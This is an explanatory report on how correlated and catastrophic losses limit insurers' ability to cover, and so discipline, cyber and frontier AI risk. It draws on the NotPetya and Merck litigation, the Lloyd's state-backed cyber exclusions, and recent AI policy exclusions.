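# Correlated and catastrophic losses as a limit on insuring cyber and frontier AI risk

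## How insurance pools risk and what shared causes do to it

Correlated losses tend to happen together because they share a cause. They can come from a hurricane that damages ten thousand houses in one night, or from a fault in software that ten thousand companies run. Insurers have long faced this problem when covering storms, floods and earthquakes. It is now central to a dispute about whether insurance companies could push the firms that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models to build them more safely.

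Some people hope that insurers will make their customers more careful, because insurers lose money when customers have accidents. Insurers therefore charge careful customers less, set conditions, inspect premises and sometimes refuse to pay. Legal scholars call this regulation by insurance. Sceptics answer that insurers do this only for losses they have agreed to cover. They say insurers decline to cover losses that could affect thousands of customers at once or exceed everything insurers own, and that an insurer saves nothing by preventing a loss it doesn't cover. Judging this objection requires understanding how insurers can afford to pay claims.

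### Pooling independent losses

An insurer charges a customer a fixed premium and promises to pay for a specified kind of loss if it happens, up to a ceiling called the policy limit. The insurer can afford this because it makes the same promise to many customers, few of whom will claim in any one year. Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015) explain in *Insurability of Cyber Risk* that this relies on the law of large numbers. When risks are independent and similar, pooling more of them is likely to bring the average loss closer to the expected loss.

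Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. Expected claims are $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of total claims (the usual measure of how much they vary around the average) is only about $10 million, so claims in a bad year are not much higher than in a good one.

Claims still exceed premiums in some years, so insurers hold capital, which is their owners' money, to pay the rest. Article 101 of the European Union's Solvency II directive, which the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, reproduces in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, requires enough capital to absorb a year's losses with 99.5% confidence. In effect, an insurer must be able to survive the worst year in 200. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors adopted the same target for large cross-border groups in December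 2024, although its standards have no legal force of their own, as Chaplin, Jaffer and Machado (2025) note in *The Standard Formula*. An insurer can also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, to pass part of its risk to a company with a wider spread of business. Under the EU rule, this can reduce the capital it must hold.

In the example, claims in the 1-in-200 year come to about $126 million. Premiums cover most of that and investors supply the rest. If investors want 8% a year on the money they put at risk, the premium P must satisfy P = E + 0.08 × (Q − P), where E is expected claims and Q is claims in the 1-in-200 year. Leaving aside the insurer's running costs, the premium is about $102 million, 2% more than expected claims.

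### What correlation does to the total

Now let the losses share causes. Correlation, written r, runs from 0 for independent losses to 1 for losses that always strike together. For n equal policies, each with variance s² (the square of its standard deviation) and each pair with correlation r:

variance of total losses = n × s² × [1 + (n − 1)r]

If each of n policies has a loss variance of s² and the losses on any two policies have correlation r, the variance of the pool's total loss is n × s² + n(n − 1) × r × s². The first term comes from the individual policies and the second from the pairs. The second term grows roughly with the square of n, so if r is positive, it makes up nearly all of the variance in a large pool.

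The relevant measure for an insurer is the standard deviation as a share of expected claims. With r at zero, that share keeps falling as the pool grows, from 10% at 10,000 policies to 1% at a million. With r at 0.01, it is about 100% at 10,000 policies, and expanding the pool to a million lowers it by only half a percentage point. At that correlation, 10,000 policies spread risk no better than 99 independent ones.

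In the most extreme case, one shared event causes every loss. The insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the remaining year.

| | Independent losses | Correlation of 0.01 | One event causes every loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly claims | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard deviation | about $10 million | about $100 million | about $1 billion |
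| Claims in a 1-in-200 year | about $126 million | about $358 million | $10 billion |
| Premium, with capital at 8% | about $102 million | about $119 million | about $830 million |

Expected claims are the same across the top row, so the whole rise in price, from $102 million to $830 million, is the cost of holding capital that goes unused in 99 years out of 100.

*The Unholy Trinity* (Kousky and Cooke, 2009) models almost the same case for disaster insurance, with 10,000 policies, a 1% chance of loss and the 1-in-200 standard. The insurer must charge 1.26 times the expected loss if policies are independent, 1.85 times at a correlation of 0.001, and 3.58 times at 0.01. At the highest price, no homeowner in the model would rationally buy. These prices are higher than the table's because the insurer must cover a bad year from premiums alone. If it could obtain capital at 8%, it would need to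 charge only 1.19 times the expected loss at a correlation of 0.01. Mild correlation is therefore expensive, but whether it makes a market unviable depends heavily on access to capital.

The middle column also assumes, as Kousky and Cooke do, that yearly totals follow a bell curve, but they need not. Suppose the 10,000 policies are independent except for one event, expected once in 10,000 years, that hits them all. The correlation is again about 0.01 and the standard deviation again about $100 million, yet the 1-in-200 year costs only about $125 million. An insurer could comfortably meet the capital rule and still owe $10 billion it does not have if that event happened. A 1-in-200 standard does not account for anything rarer, so it cannot by itself force an insurer to stop covering a very rare catastrophe, and it may even leave the insurer free to sell policies whose claims it could not pay.

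Kousky and Cooke call the underlying problem tail dependence, meaning that losses which look unrelated in ordinary years coincide in extreme ones. In Florida, flood damage and wind damage often occur separately, but a severe hurricane brings both. Hurricane Katrina produced claims on cargo, floating casinos, workers' compensation and life insurance at the same time, a combination insurers would have had little reason to expect from the records of quiet years.

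### Three obstacles that look like one

People who call a risk "uninsurable" may mean that it hits many policyholders at once, that a single loss could exceed all the money available, or that nobody can estimate its probability. A risk can have any one of these problems without the others.

Losses that hit many policyholders at once can still be insured, because a reinsurer can combine many pools whose disasters are unrelated, such as an earthquake in Japan and a hurricane in Florida. This is why catastrophe reinsurance exists. Suppose a reinsurer covers a hundred pools like the one in the right-hand column, each with an independent 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster. It expects one disaster in an average year and four in a 1-in-200 year. It therefore needs $40 billion, or $400 million per pool instead of $10 billion, and the premium per pool falls from about $830 million to about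 $122 million.

Pooling works only while the disasters are unrelated, and Kousky and Cooke show how easily that condition fails. The average correlation between flood claims in two randomly chosen US counties was 0.04, which few analysts would notice. Between two groups of 100 counties it was 0.23, and between two groups of 500 it was 0.71. Weak correlations between customers thus become strong correlations between the portfolios that reinsurers cover.

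A single loss could also be too large for the market without any correlation, even if one company caused it to one set of victims. Whether the market can cover such a loss depends on its capacity, the total that insurers and reinsurers are willing to put at risk on one kind of loss. Global reinsurance capital reached $800 billion in 2026, according to Beinsure's *Record Global Reinsurance Capacity Turns Capital into Growth Ahead of 2027* (2026). Outside investors also carry insurance risk, for instance through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a named disaster occurs. *Alternative capital rose 9% in H1'26 to record $147bn* (Gallin, 2026) reports that such capital outside life insurance had reached $147 billion by mid-year, as counted by the broker Gallagher Re. The $10 billion in the example is small beside these sums, but the same money also backs insurance against hurricanes,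 earthquakes and many other perils, so only a fraction of it is available for any one new peril. A loss in the trillions would exceed all of it.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers might absorb a very large AI loss at one customer, but could not readily price an AI provider's mistake that spreads to many customers at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites his remarks.

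Unknown odds are a problem even when losses are small and independent. A premium has to include a margin for error in the estimate, and with little data that margin has no obvious maximum. Biener and colleagues observe that cyber insurers responded to scarce data with high deductibles (the part of a loss the customer bears) and low coverage limits. More years of data usually improve the estimate, but for some risks only slightly. Kousky and Cooke describe "fat-tailed" losses, whose probability falls so slowly with size that a single event can outweigh decades of earlier losses. If the tail is fat enough, the variance is infinite and the historical average never stabilizes, however many years of data it includes.

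Insurers and academics often sort such problems with a checklist that Baruch Berliner published in 1982. Biener and colleagues set it out as nine criteria:

| Group | Criterion | What an insurable risk needs |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | Randomness of loss | Independent, predictable losses |
| Actuarial | Maximum possible loss | Manageable for the insurer |
| Actuarial | Average loss per event | Moderate |
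| Actuarial | Loss exposure | Enough loss events each year |
| Actuarial | Information asymmetry | No excessive moral hazard or adverse selection |
| Market | Premium | Covers the insurer's costs, and customers can afford it |
| Market | Cover limits | Acceptable to customers |
| Societal | Public policy | Consistent with social values |
| Societal | Legal restrictions | The law permits the cover |

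Adverse selection, in the fifth row, is the tendency of riskier customers to buy more cover. The checklist's first criterion combines independence and predictability, which is a weakness here because "fails on randomness" can mean either that losses share a cause or that their odds are unknown. Leung and colleagues condense the list to six criteria and keep independence and predictability separate.

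Passing the checklist can also be misleading. Biener and colleagues applied it to 994 cyber losses from a database that ended in 2009. They found that 16.8% of the incidents also involved a loss at another firm, and judged the maximum possible loss manageable, partly because insurers protect themselves with coverage limits. They made that judgment two years before the NotPetya malware spread in 2017. Coverage limits also make a loss manageable for the insurer by leaving someone else to bear the amount above the limit.

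### Regulation by insurance and moral hazard

It matters who bears the remaining losses because insurers have reason to prevent the losses they keep. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that private insurers can outperform government at controlling risky conduct. The condensed version published by the Cato Institute gives two reasons why insurers want fewer accidents. First, an insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and win customers from its rivals. Second, once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps the money it would have paid out for any covered loss that doesn't happen.

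Price is the basic tool insurers use to encourage precautions. Car insurers often gave a 20% discount to owners who fitted Lojack, a tracker for stolen cars, and let each owner decide whether the device was worth having. Insurers also make some precautions a condition of cover. Pollution insurers send engineers to inspect how a landfill is built and how its operator disposes of waste. Insurers can turn an applicant away, or refuse a claim after finding that the customer lied on the application form. Sometimes they work together, as when they developed fire codes that builders and lawmakers later adopted.

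Economists have traditionally stressed the opposite effect, moral hazard, in which people have less incentive to take care because someone else bears the loss. The effect grows stronger as cover becomes more complete, and insurers use deductibles and inspections largely to contain it. Insurance improves safety only where insurers' efforts outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this balance the net regulatory effect.

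An exclusion is a clause that removes a named kind of loss from a policy. The insurer no longer gains from preventing that loss, but the customer has more reason to prevent it because it must pay for the damage itself. That reason weakens once the possible damage exceeds what the customer owns, because bankruptcy limits how much it pays. An exclusion for catastrophes can therefore leave neither the insurer nor the customer facing the full cost.

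### The argument, step by step

1. Many businesses come to rely on the same software or AI model, so one fault can reach all of them. Alternatively, one developer's system can do more damage than insurers could ever pay for.
2. Pooling stops working. Each new policy adds to the insurer's accumulation, the total it would owe across all its policies from one event, and does little to make that total more predictable.
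3. To keep its promises the insurer needs capital close to the whole accumulation, and the premium has to pay for that capital. This step fails if reinsurers can spread the event among unrelated risks, and it gets stronger if nobody can estimate the odds.
4. Customers will not pay such a premium, or investors will not supply the capital at any price. The insurer keeps the everyday part of the risk and sheds the rest through an exclusion or a low policy limit.
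5. The insurer now saves nothing by preventing the catastrophe, so it has no reason to price it, inspect for it or attach conditions to it. Some protection may survive by accident, where precautions against everyday losses also happen to prevent large ones.
6. Insurance therefore does little to restrain catastrophic AI risk, even if it handles ordinary AI failures well.

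## The evidence from cyber: NotPetya, the Merck case and the Lloyd's exclusions

Cyber insurance is a real-world test of the early steps of this argument. Insurers cover hacking and computer failures at businesses that run the same software, and in June 2017 one piece of malware hit hundreds of organizations at once.

### How NotPetya spread and who paid

The NotPetya malware spread through M.E.Doc, a program that companies in Ukraine used to send tax and invoice data to the government. *Merck & Co. v. Ace Am. Ins. Co.* (New Jersey Appellate Division, 2023), a ruling in the lawsuit that followed, describes the attack. By mid-April 2017, hackers had broken into the systems of M.E.Doc's maker and hidden a backdoor, a secret means of access, in the program's updates, which customers' computers downloaded automatically. On 27 June, NotPetya began encrypting files on customers' networks. It displayed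 a ransom demand, but no decryption key existed (the law firm Kennedys, *What is Hostile or Warlike?*), so the data was lost for good.

The American drug company Merck ran M.E.Doc on a server in Ukraine. NotPetya spread to about 10,000 machines in Merck's global network within ninety seconds of the first infection, and eventually to more than 40,000. Merck said the attack disrupted its manufacturing, research and sales. The malware reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil producer Rosneft.

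The Carnegie Endowment (2020) gives an estimate of $10 billion for the total damage from NotPetya. Insurers' share came to more than $3 billion, according to Property Claim Services (PCS), a unit of the data company Verisk that tallies insured losses. WannaCry, another worldwide malware outbreak in 2017, cost insurers only $50–60 million.

Most of the insured losses from NotPetya fell on policies that weren't sold as cyber insurance. PCS attributed about 85% of them to silent cover in property policies, as Gallin (2019) reports in *NotPetya insured loss could creep 30%+ as tail develops*. When PCS's running total stood at $2.7 billion, just over $300 million came from policies that explicitly covered cyber-attacks, according to the trade publication Artemis. An insurer that hasn't noticed a risk in its policies has no reason to charge for it or to ask how well a customer's network would withstand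 it, so silent cover leaves the insurer with the loss without encouraging prevention.

Insurers could easily afford the NotPetya losses. PCS had counted 57 property catastrophes of more than $1 billion in the United States and Canada since 2008, and called NotPetya "a drop in the bucket" by comparison. The loss was also concentrated, since Merck's claim alone equalled nearly half of PCS's total for NotPetya. The attack is good evidence that a shared cause can surprise insurers, but not that such a loss is too large for them to pay.

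### The Merck lawsuit

Merck had 26 property insurance policies, with total limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. They were "all risks" policies, which cover any physical damage they do not exclude. They expressly counted corrupted data as physical damage, and they covered lost income if a malicious act stopped Merck's computers from working. The cover was therefore less "silent" than the PCS label suggests, because the insurers had agreed to pay for damaged data. The dispute was over whether they had excluded damage by a foreign state's hackers.

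Merck put its losses at $1.4 billion. Most of its 30 insurers and reinsurers refused to pay (Insurance Journal, 2019), citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, a military force or their agents. Merck sued in August 2018. Many insurers settled, but eight were still contesting the claim by the time of the appeal, according to *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn't Apply to NotPetya Attack* (Sams, 2023). About $699 million of cover remained in dispute, just under 40% of the total.

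The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit, but argued that the ordinary meaning of "hostile" includes any act of ill will by a government. Merck argued that the clause applied only to the use of armed force, so it did not cover a cyber-attack even if Russia was behind it.

On 6 December 2021 the trial court ruled for Merck. It observed that no court had applied a war exclusion to anything similar. Insurers knew that states were carrying out cyber-attacks but had not changed the wording, so Merck could reasonably assume that the exclusion applied only to traditional warfare.

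The appeal court upheld that result on 1 May 2023. Under New Jersey law, an insurer must prove that an exclusion applies, and courts read exclusions narrowly. The judges held that this exclusion required military action. An attack on an accounting software company and its civilian customers did not qualify, whether a private hacker or a government had launched it. The outcome depended on the clause's meaning, so neither court had to decide whether Russia was responsible. The appeal judges also declined to say which cyber-attacks the clause might exclude. Trout cites a trade press report of a settlement in January 2024.

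The food company Mondelez had sued its insurer, Zurich, over a similar refusal to pay for NotPetya damage. They settled in 2022 on undisclosed terms, so the case produced no verdict on the exclusion.

Kennedys, writing from the insurers' side, argued that the trial ruling was wrong. The court had relied mostly on cases older than the internet, including one about a soldier killed in Korea and one about two ships that collided during the First World War. It never defined "traditional" warfare and did not address the word "hostile". Kennedys pointed out that the exclusion does not name bombs or rockets either, so the absence of the word "cyber" should not be taken to mean that cyberattacks are not covered by the exclusion. Kennedys also thought the evidence against Russia was unusually strong. The United States and its closest intelligence allies had blamed the Russian government by mid-February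 2018, and American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020.

The complaint about "hostile" has some force. The appeal court considered it and held that an exclusion carries the narrowest plain meaning of its words, and that the insurers had picked the broadest. Courts in other countries could disagree, and the law firm Simmons & Simmons (2026), in *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance*, thinks an English court might well do so.

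War exclusions are an old response to catastrophic loss, and London insurers were already using them in marine policies in the eighteenth century. The appeal court quoted its own explanation from 1992, that insurers base their premiums on civilian experience and cannot evaluate the risks of war. Kennedys makes the same argument about cyber war, and adds that the combined losses could endanger the whole cyber insurance market. That may be true of a future attack, but the Merck dispute was about losses within the limits the insurers had agreed to.

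### What Lloyd's required

Insurers were already rewriting their policies before the courts ruled. In November 2021 the Lloyd's Market Association published four model exclusions for standalone cyber policies, which cover cyber risk and nothing else. Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many separate groups of underwriters called syndicates sell insurance, made such exclusions compulsory in August 2022. Its bulletin Y5381 applied to standalone cyber policies from 31 March 2023. Simmons & Simmons set out the minimum that a clause must do:

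1. Exclude losses from war, declared or not, unless the policy already has a separate war exclusion.
2. Exclude losses from state-backed cyber-attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities.
3. Make clear whether the policy still covers computers located outside the affected state.
4. Give the insurer and the customer a robust basis for agreeing which state was behind an attack.

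Outside war, the minimum exclusion is narrow. A state's hackers could wipe the data of one company or a hundred, and the policy could still pay if the attack did not significantly harm any country's functioning or security. Nobody knows exactly where that threshold lies. Simmons & Simmons ask, for instance, whether the exclusion still applies if a country restores its security quickly.

The fourth requirement is hard to meet because hackers hide their origins. Under the 2021 model clauses, which Kennedys reproduces, the main test is whether the government of the country where the damaged computers are located blames another state. Until it does, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference, and it pays nothing in the meantime. If the government takes too long or cannot decide, the insurer must prove the case with other evidence. The United States and its allies took more than seven months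 to blame Russia for NotPetya, and a company with 40,000 disabled computers needs money much sooner than that.

In May 2024 a second bulletin, Y5433, tightened the rules. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Lloyd's, 2024) sorts the clauses in use into seven types:

| Type | What the clause excludes | Status under Y5433 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All state-backed cyber-attacks | Allowed |
| 2 | State-backed attacks in a war, and all losses from others that significantly impair a state | Allowed |
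| 3 | State-backed attacks in a war, and losses inside a state that another such attack significantly impairs | Allowed |
| 4 | Losses inside warring states, and losses inside a state that a non-war attack significantly impairs | Barred from January 2025 |
| 5 | State-backed attacks in a war, and others that provoke a state to use force and broadly damage infrastructure | Allowed |
| 6 | Varies: clauses that fall short of Y5381 but have temporary permission | Barred once permission expires |
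| 7 | Too little or nothing: non-compliant clauses, or no clause | Barred from July 2024, or January 2025 for reinsurance |

Y5433 also extended the requirements to reinsurance and to policies that combine cyber with other cover. Syndicates may still insure cyber-attacks that form part of a conventional war, but only through a clear and separate grant of cover. Lloyd's said it wanted syndicates to take on state-backed attacks in "a controlled and measurable way". A syndicate that sells such cover openly has to decide what to charge for it, so the rule still lets insurers price part of the risk.

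Suppose Merck had held a cyber policy with one of these clauses in 2017. A type 1 clause would have excluded the whole loss once the insurer showed that Russia was responsible. Under type 2, the insurer would also have needed to show that the attack was part of a war or had significantly impaired a state such as Ukraine. Under type 3, damage to Merck's computers outside Ukraine would have remained covered unless the attack was part of a war. The parties would surely have disputed whether it was, since the White House had linked NotPetya to "the ongoing conflict" in Ukraine.

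Merck claimed under property policies, which Y5381 does not cover and which were dealt with separately. In 2019 Britain's insurance regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, told insurers to plan how to reduce unintended cyber exposure, and Lloyd's then required every class of policy to either include or exclude cyber losses. Simmons & Simmons say that the rush to comply left wordings inconsistent, and that insurers outside Lloyd's can still leave cyber unmentioned in their policies. Many of those insurers still use war exclusions close to a text that predates the Second World War. According to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024), some Lloyd's syndicates complained that Y5381 put them at a disadvantage against such rivals.

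Courts have yet to settle what the new clauses mean. Simmons & Simmons described them in March 2026 as "largely untested".

### Did insurers price the extreme losses?

Trout argues that insurers have handled catastrophic cyber risk fairly well. The US cyber loss ratio was 32.4% in 2017, lower than in the years before and below the 40–60% insurers usually aim for, even though WannaCry and NotPetya both struck that year. Premiums stayed stable through 2019. Among insurers that wrote the largest and most complex cyber policies, only about the worst 5% paid out more than they earned in premiums between 2015 and 2017, and their loss ratios rarely went above about 130%.

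Trout's more recent example is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from a security company crashed computers around the world. It cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports showed no substantial rise in premiums.

The low 2017 ratio cannot show that insurers had priced in the losses from NotPetya. It comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents US state regulators. The NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* counts standalone cyber policies and cyber cover sold in packages, but not claims on ordinary property policies like Merck's. Most of NotPetya's insured cost fell outside the policies the report counts, and property insurers hadn't expected to pay for such a loss.

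There is a broader difficulty with using loss ratios to judge the pricing of rare events. An insurer facing one disaster a century will report excellent results in most years whether it charges enough or far too little. Only the disaster, or a very long record, can tell the two apart. Harm that nobody insured leaves no trace in the ratio either. Trout notes that the SolarWinds hack of 2020, a major security breach for the US government, was largely uninsured. Trout also grants that insurers' profits reflect "extensive exclusions and sublimits for catastrophic scenarios" as well as good pricing. (A sublimit is a lower cap on one kind of loss within a policy.)

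The CrowdStrike outage is better evidence for Trout. A single fault hit many businesses at once, and insurers covered it and went on selling the cover, so they don't refuse every correlated loss. No state was involved, so the exclusions that Lloyd's requires would not have applied. But the loss was modest, since even the top estimate of $1.5 billion worldwide was only about a sixth of the $9.14 billion that American customers paid in cyber premiums that year.

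Steady prices also don't prove that insurers had foreseen the CrowdStrike outage. Cyber insurance rates have fallen for four years in a row, according to Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* (2026). Swiss Re, one of the largest reinsurers, estimates that rates fell about 13% in 2025 and 5% in 2026, and says that available capacity still exceeds demand, Reinsurance News reports. With so many insurers competing for customers, one that wanted to charge more after the outage would have struggled to do so.

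Cyber insurance prices have kept falling even as claims have grown. The US loss ratio rose from 48.7% in 2024 to 53% in 2025, its highest since the ransomware surge during the pandemic, and US rates fell for an eighth straight quarter in early 2026 (Hinton 2026, *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*). Insurers can still profit at that ratio, and S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* describes the business as "broadly profitable".

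Loss ratios jumped during the ransomware surge of 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to insurers' failure to foresee the pandemic, which pushed employees into poorly secured remote work. If so, a shared cause that insurers had not modeled again drove up claims from many customers at once. Insurers still absorbed the losses, and they quickly raised their prices to correct for them.

### How bad a cyber catastrophe could be

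Nothing in this record comes close to the events that worry insurers most. Trout collects estimates of their cost, which measure quite different things:

| Year of estimate | Losses counted | Where | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Insured, likelihood not stated | World | £20 billion |
| 2015 | Economic, over five years, in chosen scenarios | US | $1,024 billion |
| 2018 | Economic, 1-in-100 year | World, financial sector only | $270–350 billion |
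| 2019 | Insured, in chosen scenarios | US | $23.8 billion |
| 2022 | Insured, in chosen scenarios | UK | £29 billion |
| 2023 | Economic, over five years, in chosen scenarios | US | $1,100 billion |
| 2023 | Insured, 1-in-250 year | US | $30 billion |

The economic figures include slower growth over several years, which no cyber policy covers. The insured figures are lower partly because policy limits and exclusions leave out some of the damage. An insured loss of $30 billion could therefore accompany far greater harm. Trout suggests that the estimates may agree to within a factor of ten once adjusted for these differences.

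The US cyber market collected $9.46 billion in premiums in 2025. If another NotPetya caused $3 billion of insured losses, all in that market, it would add about 32 percentage points to the loss ratio and take it to roughly 85%. Insurers could survive a year that bad. A $30 billion event would cost more than three years of premiums, and most of it would have to come from insurers' and reinsurers' capital, with reinsurers providing much of that capital. Cyber insurers pass on about half of their premiums to reinsurers, far more than in other kinds of insurance, according to the Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry research body.

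*The age of interconnected risks*, a September 2026 study by Swiss Re's research institute and the London School of Economics, considers the most extreme events. Three companies controlled 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024, so one outage can produce claims from otherwise unrelated customers under several kinds of policy. The study concludes that "extreme cyber accumulation" and similar risks "by definition exceed the private-sector risk-bearing capacity" (quoted in Hinton 2026, *Swiss Re*). Because this is true "by definition", it tells readers which events count as extreme, but not the dollar amount at which private insurance runs out. The study proposes sharing such losses with governments and outside investors, a remedy in which Swiss Re has a commercial interest.

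Swiss Re finds that capacity exceeds demand and that extreme accumulation exceeds capacity. These findings are compatible because insurers have more than enough capital for the policies they now sell, and those policies exclude or cap much of the worst damage.

It is harder to establish whether this has made companies less careful, because neither loss ratios nor prices measure prevention. Some precautions work against any attacker. Offline backups that an insurer requires because of ransomware also help a customer recover from a foreign military's data-wiping malware. Other defences would have done less against NotPetya, which came through a software supplier's routine updates and a backdoor that antivirus software failed to detect. Protection against that route depends on the supplier's own security, which an insurer that covers only the supplier's customers has little power to inspect.

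## The case that AI losses will be too correlated to insure

The insurance-law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff expect AI insurance to develop the way cyber insurance has. Their paper *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) argues that most companies rely on AI models from a few large developers, so a malfunction or vulnerability in one popular model could quickly affect a large share of an insurer's customers. They think insurers will probably exclude some of these losses or cap the amount of AI cover they sell. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they add that when insurers are wary of selling large policies, some companies may disregard catastrophic risks entirely, even if the law would hold them liable.

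Correlation is only part of Schwarcz and Wolff's case, and most of the rest concerns ordinary losses. Cyber insurers usually set premiums by a company's revenue and industry because they can't tell from a questionnaire whether it has configured its defences properly, so careful companies get little reward. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI, where insurers have less data and experts disagree about which precautions work. If they are right, insurance would do little for safety even if it covered every AI loss in full.

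As a precedent, they point out that many cyber insurers exclude state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure. But most of the exclusion clauses that Lloyd's allows are narrower than this suggests, and insurers paid claims from the CrowdStrike outage. The cyber record therefore supports the more limited prediction that insurers will stop covering the most extreme shared AI losses but still cover many of the moderate ones.

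### How one fault could reach many policyholders

A faulty model update is the simplest way for AI losses to become correlated. Developers often host their models themselves, so a change to a model reaches every business that uses it, except any that have chosen to stay on an older version. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the examples of a model that repeats the same wrong medical diagnosis and one that is biased against certain job applicants. But the same error would not cost every business the same amount. A hospital whose doctors check each diagnosis may lose nothing, while one that acts on the model's output automatically could face many claims.

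An outage at an AI developer, or at the cloud company that hosts its models, would interrupt work at many customers at once. The nearest precedent is the CrowdStrike outage, which cost insurers no more than $1.5 billion. An AI outage would probably have to last longer, or hit businesses with no other way to do the work, to cost insurers much more.

Attackers could also find one weakness and exploit it everywhere. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organization RAND call this a universal attack in *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), which Hinton (2026) summarizes in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. An attacker can target the customers with the most to lose, whereas a faulty update harms whichever customers depend on it.

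An AI-assisted attack can harm companies that don't use AI, because attackers can use a model to break into ordinary software such as an operating system. CSIS cites an estimate by Gallagher Re that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. Companies that once had months to install a fix may now all be exposed on the same day, which makes their losses more correlated. AI could also increase the number of victims. William Altman of the risk-modeling firm CyberCube points out that ransomware used to require a paid team, so criminals attacked only targets worth the expense. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig documented a ransomware operation in which a person chose the target and an AI agent did the rest.

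Romanosky and Robinson also describe "legal shock", which can cause correlated losses without any technical failure. If a court or regulator decides that a common use of AI is unlawful, every company that adopted it becomes open to claims, perhaps long after insurers sold the policies covering those claims.

If a faulty model cost each of 10,000 deployers $1 million, the total would be $10 billion, the same as the worst case in the earlier example of 10,000 policies. The world's reinsurers could pay that much, but it is less clear that they could diversify the risk, because businesses in Florida and Japan face different natural disasters but use the same few AI models.

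Suppose there are five developers, each with 10,000 insured customers and an independent 1% yearly chance of a failure that costs those customers a total of $10 billion. A reinsurer that covers all five groups needs enough money to pay for one failure, because the chance of two or more in the same year is below 1 in 200. If capital costs 8%, as before, the premium for each group is about $241 million, compared with about $830 million for a single group on its own and $122 million if a reinsurer combines a hundred unrelated pools. Spreading the risk over only five developers removes about four-fifths of what customers would pay above their expected losses, though they still pay more than twice those losses.

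The price would fall further if the reinsurer also covered hurricanes and earthquakes. It would rise if the developers' failures shared a cause, such as the same cloud host. Shared dependence on a few models therefore makes cover expensive but not impossible. But the 1% is an assumption, and nobody knows the real figure.

### The comparison with cyber losses

CSIS argues that AI losses would spread further than cyber losses. It claims that each organization's own computer systems limit a cyber loss, because a breach at one company does not automatically reach others with the same software. A fault in a widely used AI model, it says, has no such limit. NotPetya, which spread around the world from one supplier's updates, is a clear counterexample to the claim about cyber losses. Schwarcz and Wolff, by contrast, say that cyber incidents easily cross borders and industries because companies everywhere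 depend on the same operating systems and cloud providers. CSIS itself cites the CrowdStrike outage as an example of the pattern it fears from AI.

A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Companies that run the same program on their own computers can set it up differently, and some will be better protected than others. Customers of a hosted model have less control over it, so a fault may affect them more uniformly. But a developer can withdraw a bad update for everyone at once, while nobody could recover the data that NotPetya encrypted.

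### Which insurers have excluded AI

In October 2025 Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurers, described new optional exclusions for generative AI. The exclusions, which took effect in January 2026, remove coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. They could spread widely, because about 82% of US property and casualty policies use ISO forms, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Hinton reports that RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted them.

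The insurer W.R. Berkley went further, with an exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. The *Financial Times* first reported the wording in November 2025. PYMNTS describes Berkley's exclusions as "absolute" and says they apply to policies covering company directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties. Romanosky and Robinson note that the wording would bar a claim against an executive for exaggerating what a company's AI can do. Because the exclusion covers "alleged" use, an insurer could refuse to pay as soon as a plaintiff asserts that AI was involved, however weak the evidence. Berkley has a practical reason to want broad wording, since it can be hard to prove whether AI played a part in a cyber-attack, as EconoFact observes. Broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" for customers, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh said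 in October 2026 (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

AIG and Great American filed AI exclusions too. AIG told regulators that claims from generative AI would "likely increase over time", but said it had no current plans to use its exclusion.

American states regulate insurance, and insurers often need a state's approval to change their standard policy wording. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed such requests in 2026. Approval allows an insurer to exclude this damage but doesn't require it to, as AIG's statement shows, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how many businesses have lost cover.

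Romanosky and Robinson found that the largest group of insurers neither includes nor excludes AI losses by name, while some exclude them and some expressly cover them. They used regulatory filings to identify the insurers that exclude AI losses and inferred the largest group by elimination, so this is not a count of policies. An insurer can also exclude AI in one kind of policy and not mention it in another.

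The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in silent cover. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI co-wrote its report, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, but some people in the industry dismiss such warnings as marketing for new products. The broker Gallagher thinks reliance on a few model providers makes large silent losses more likely.

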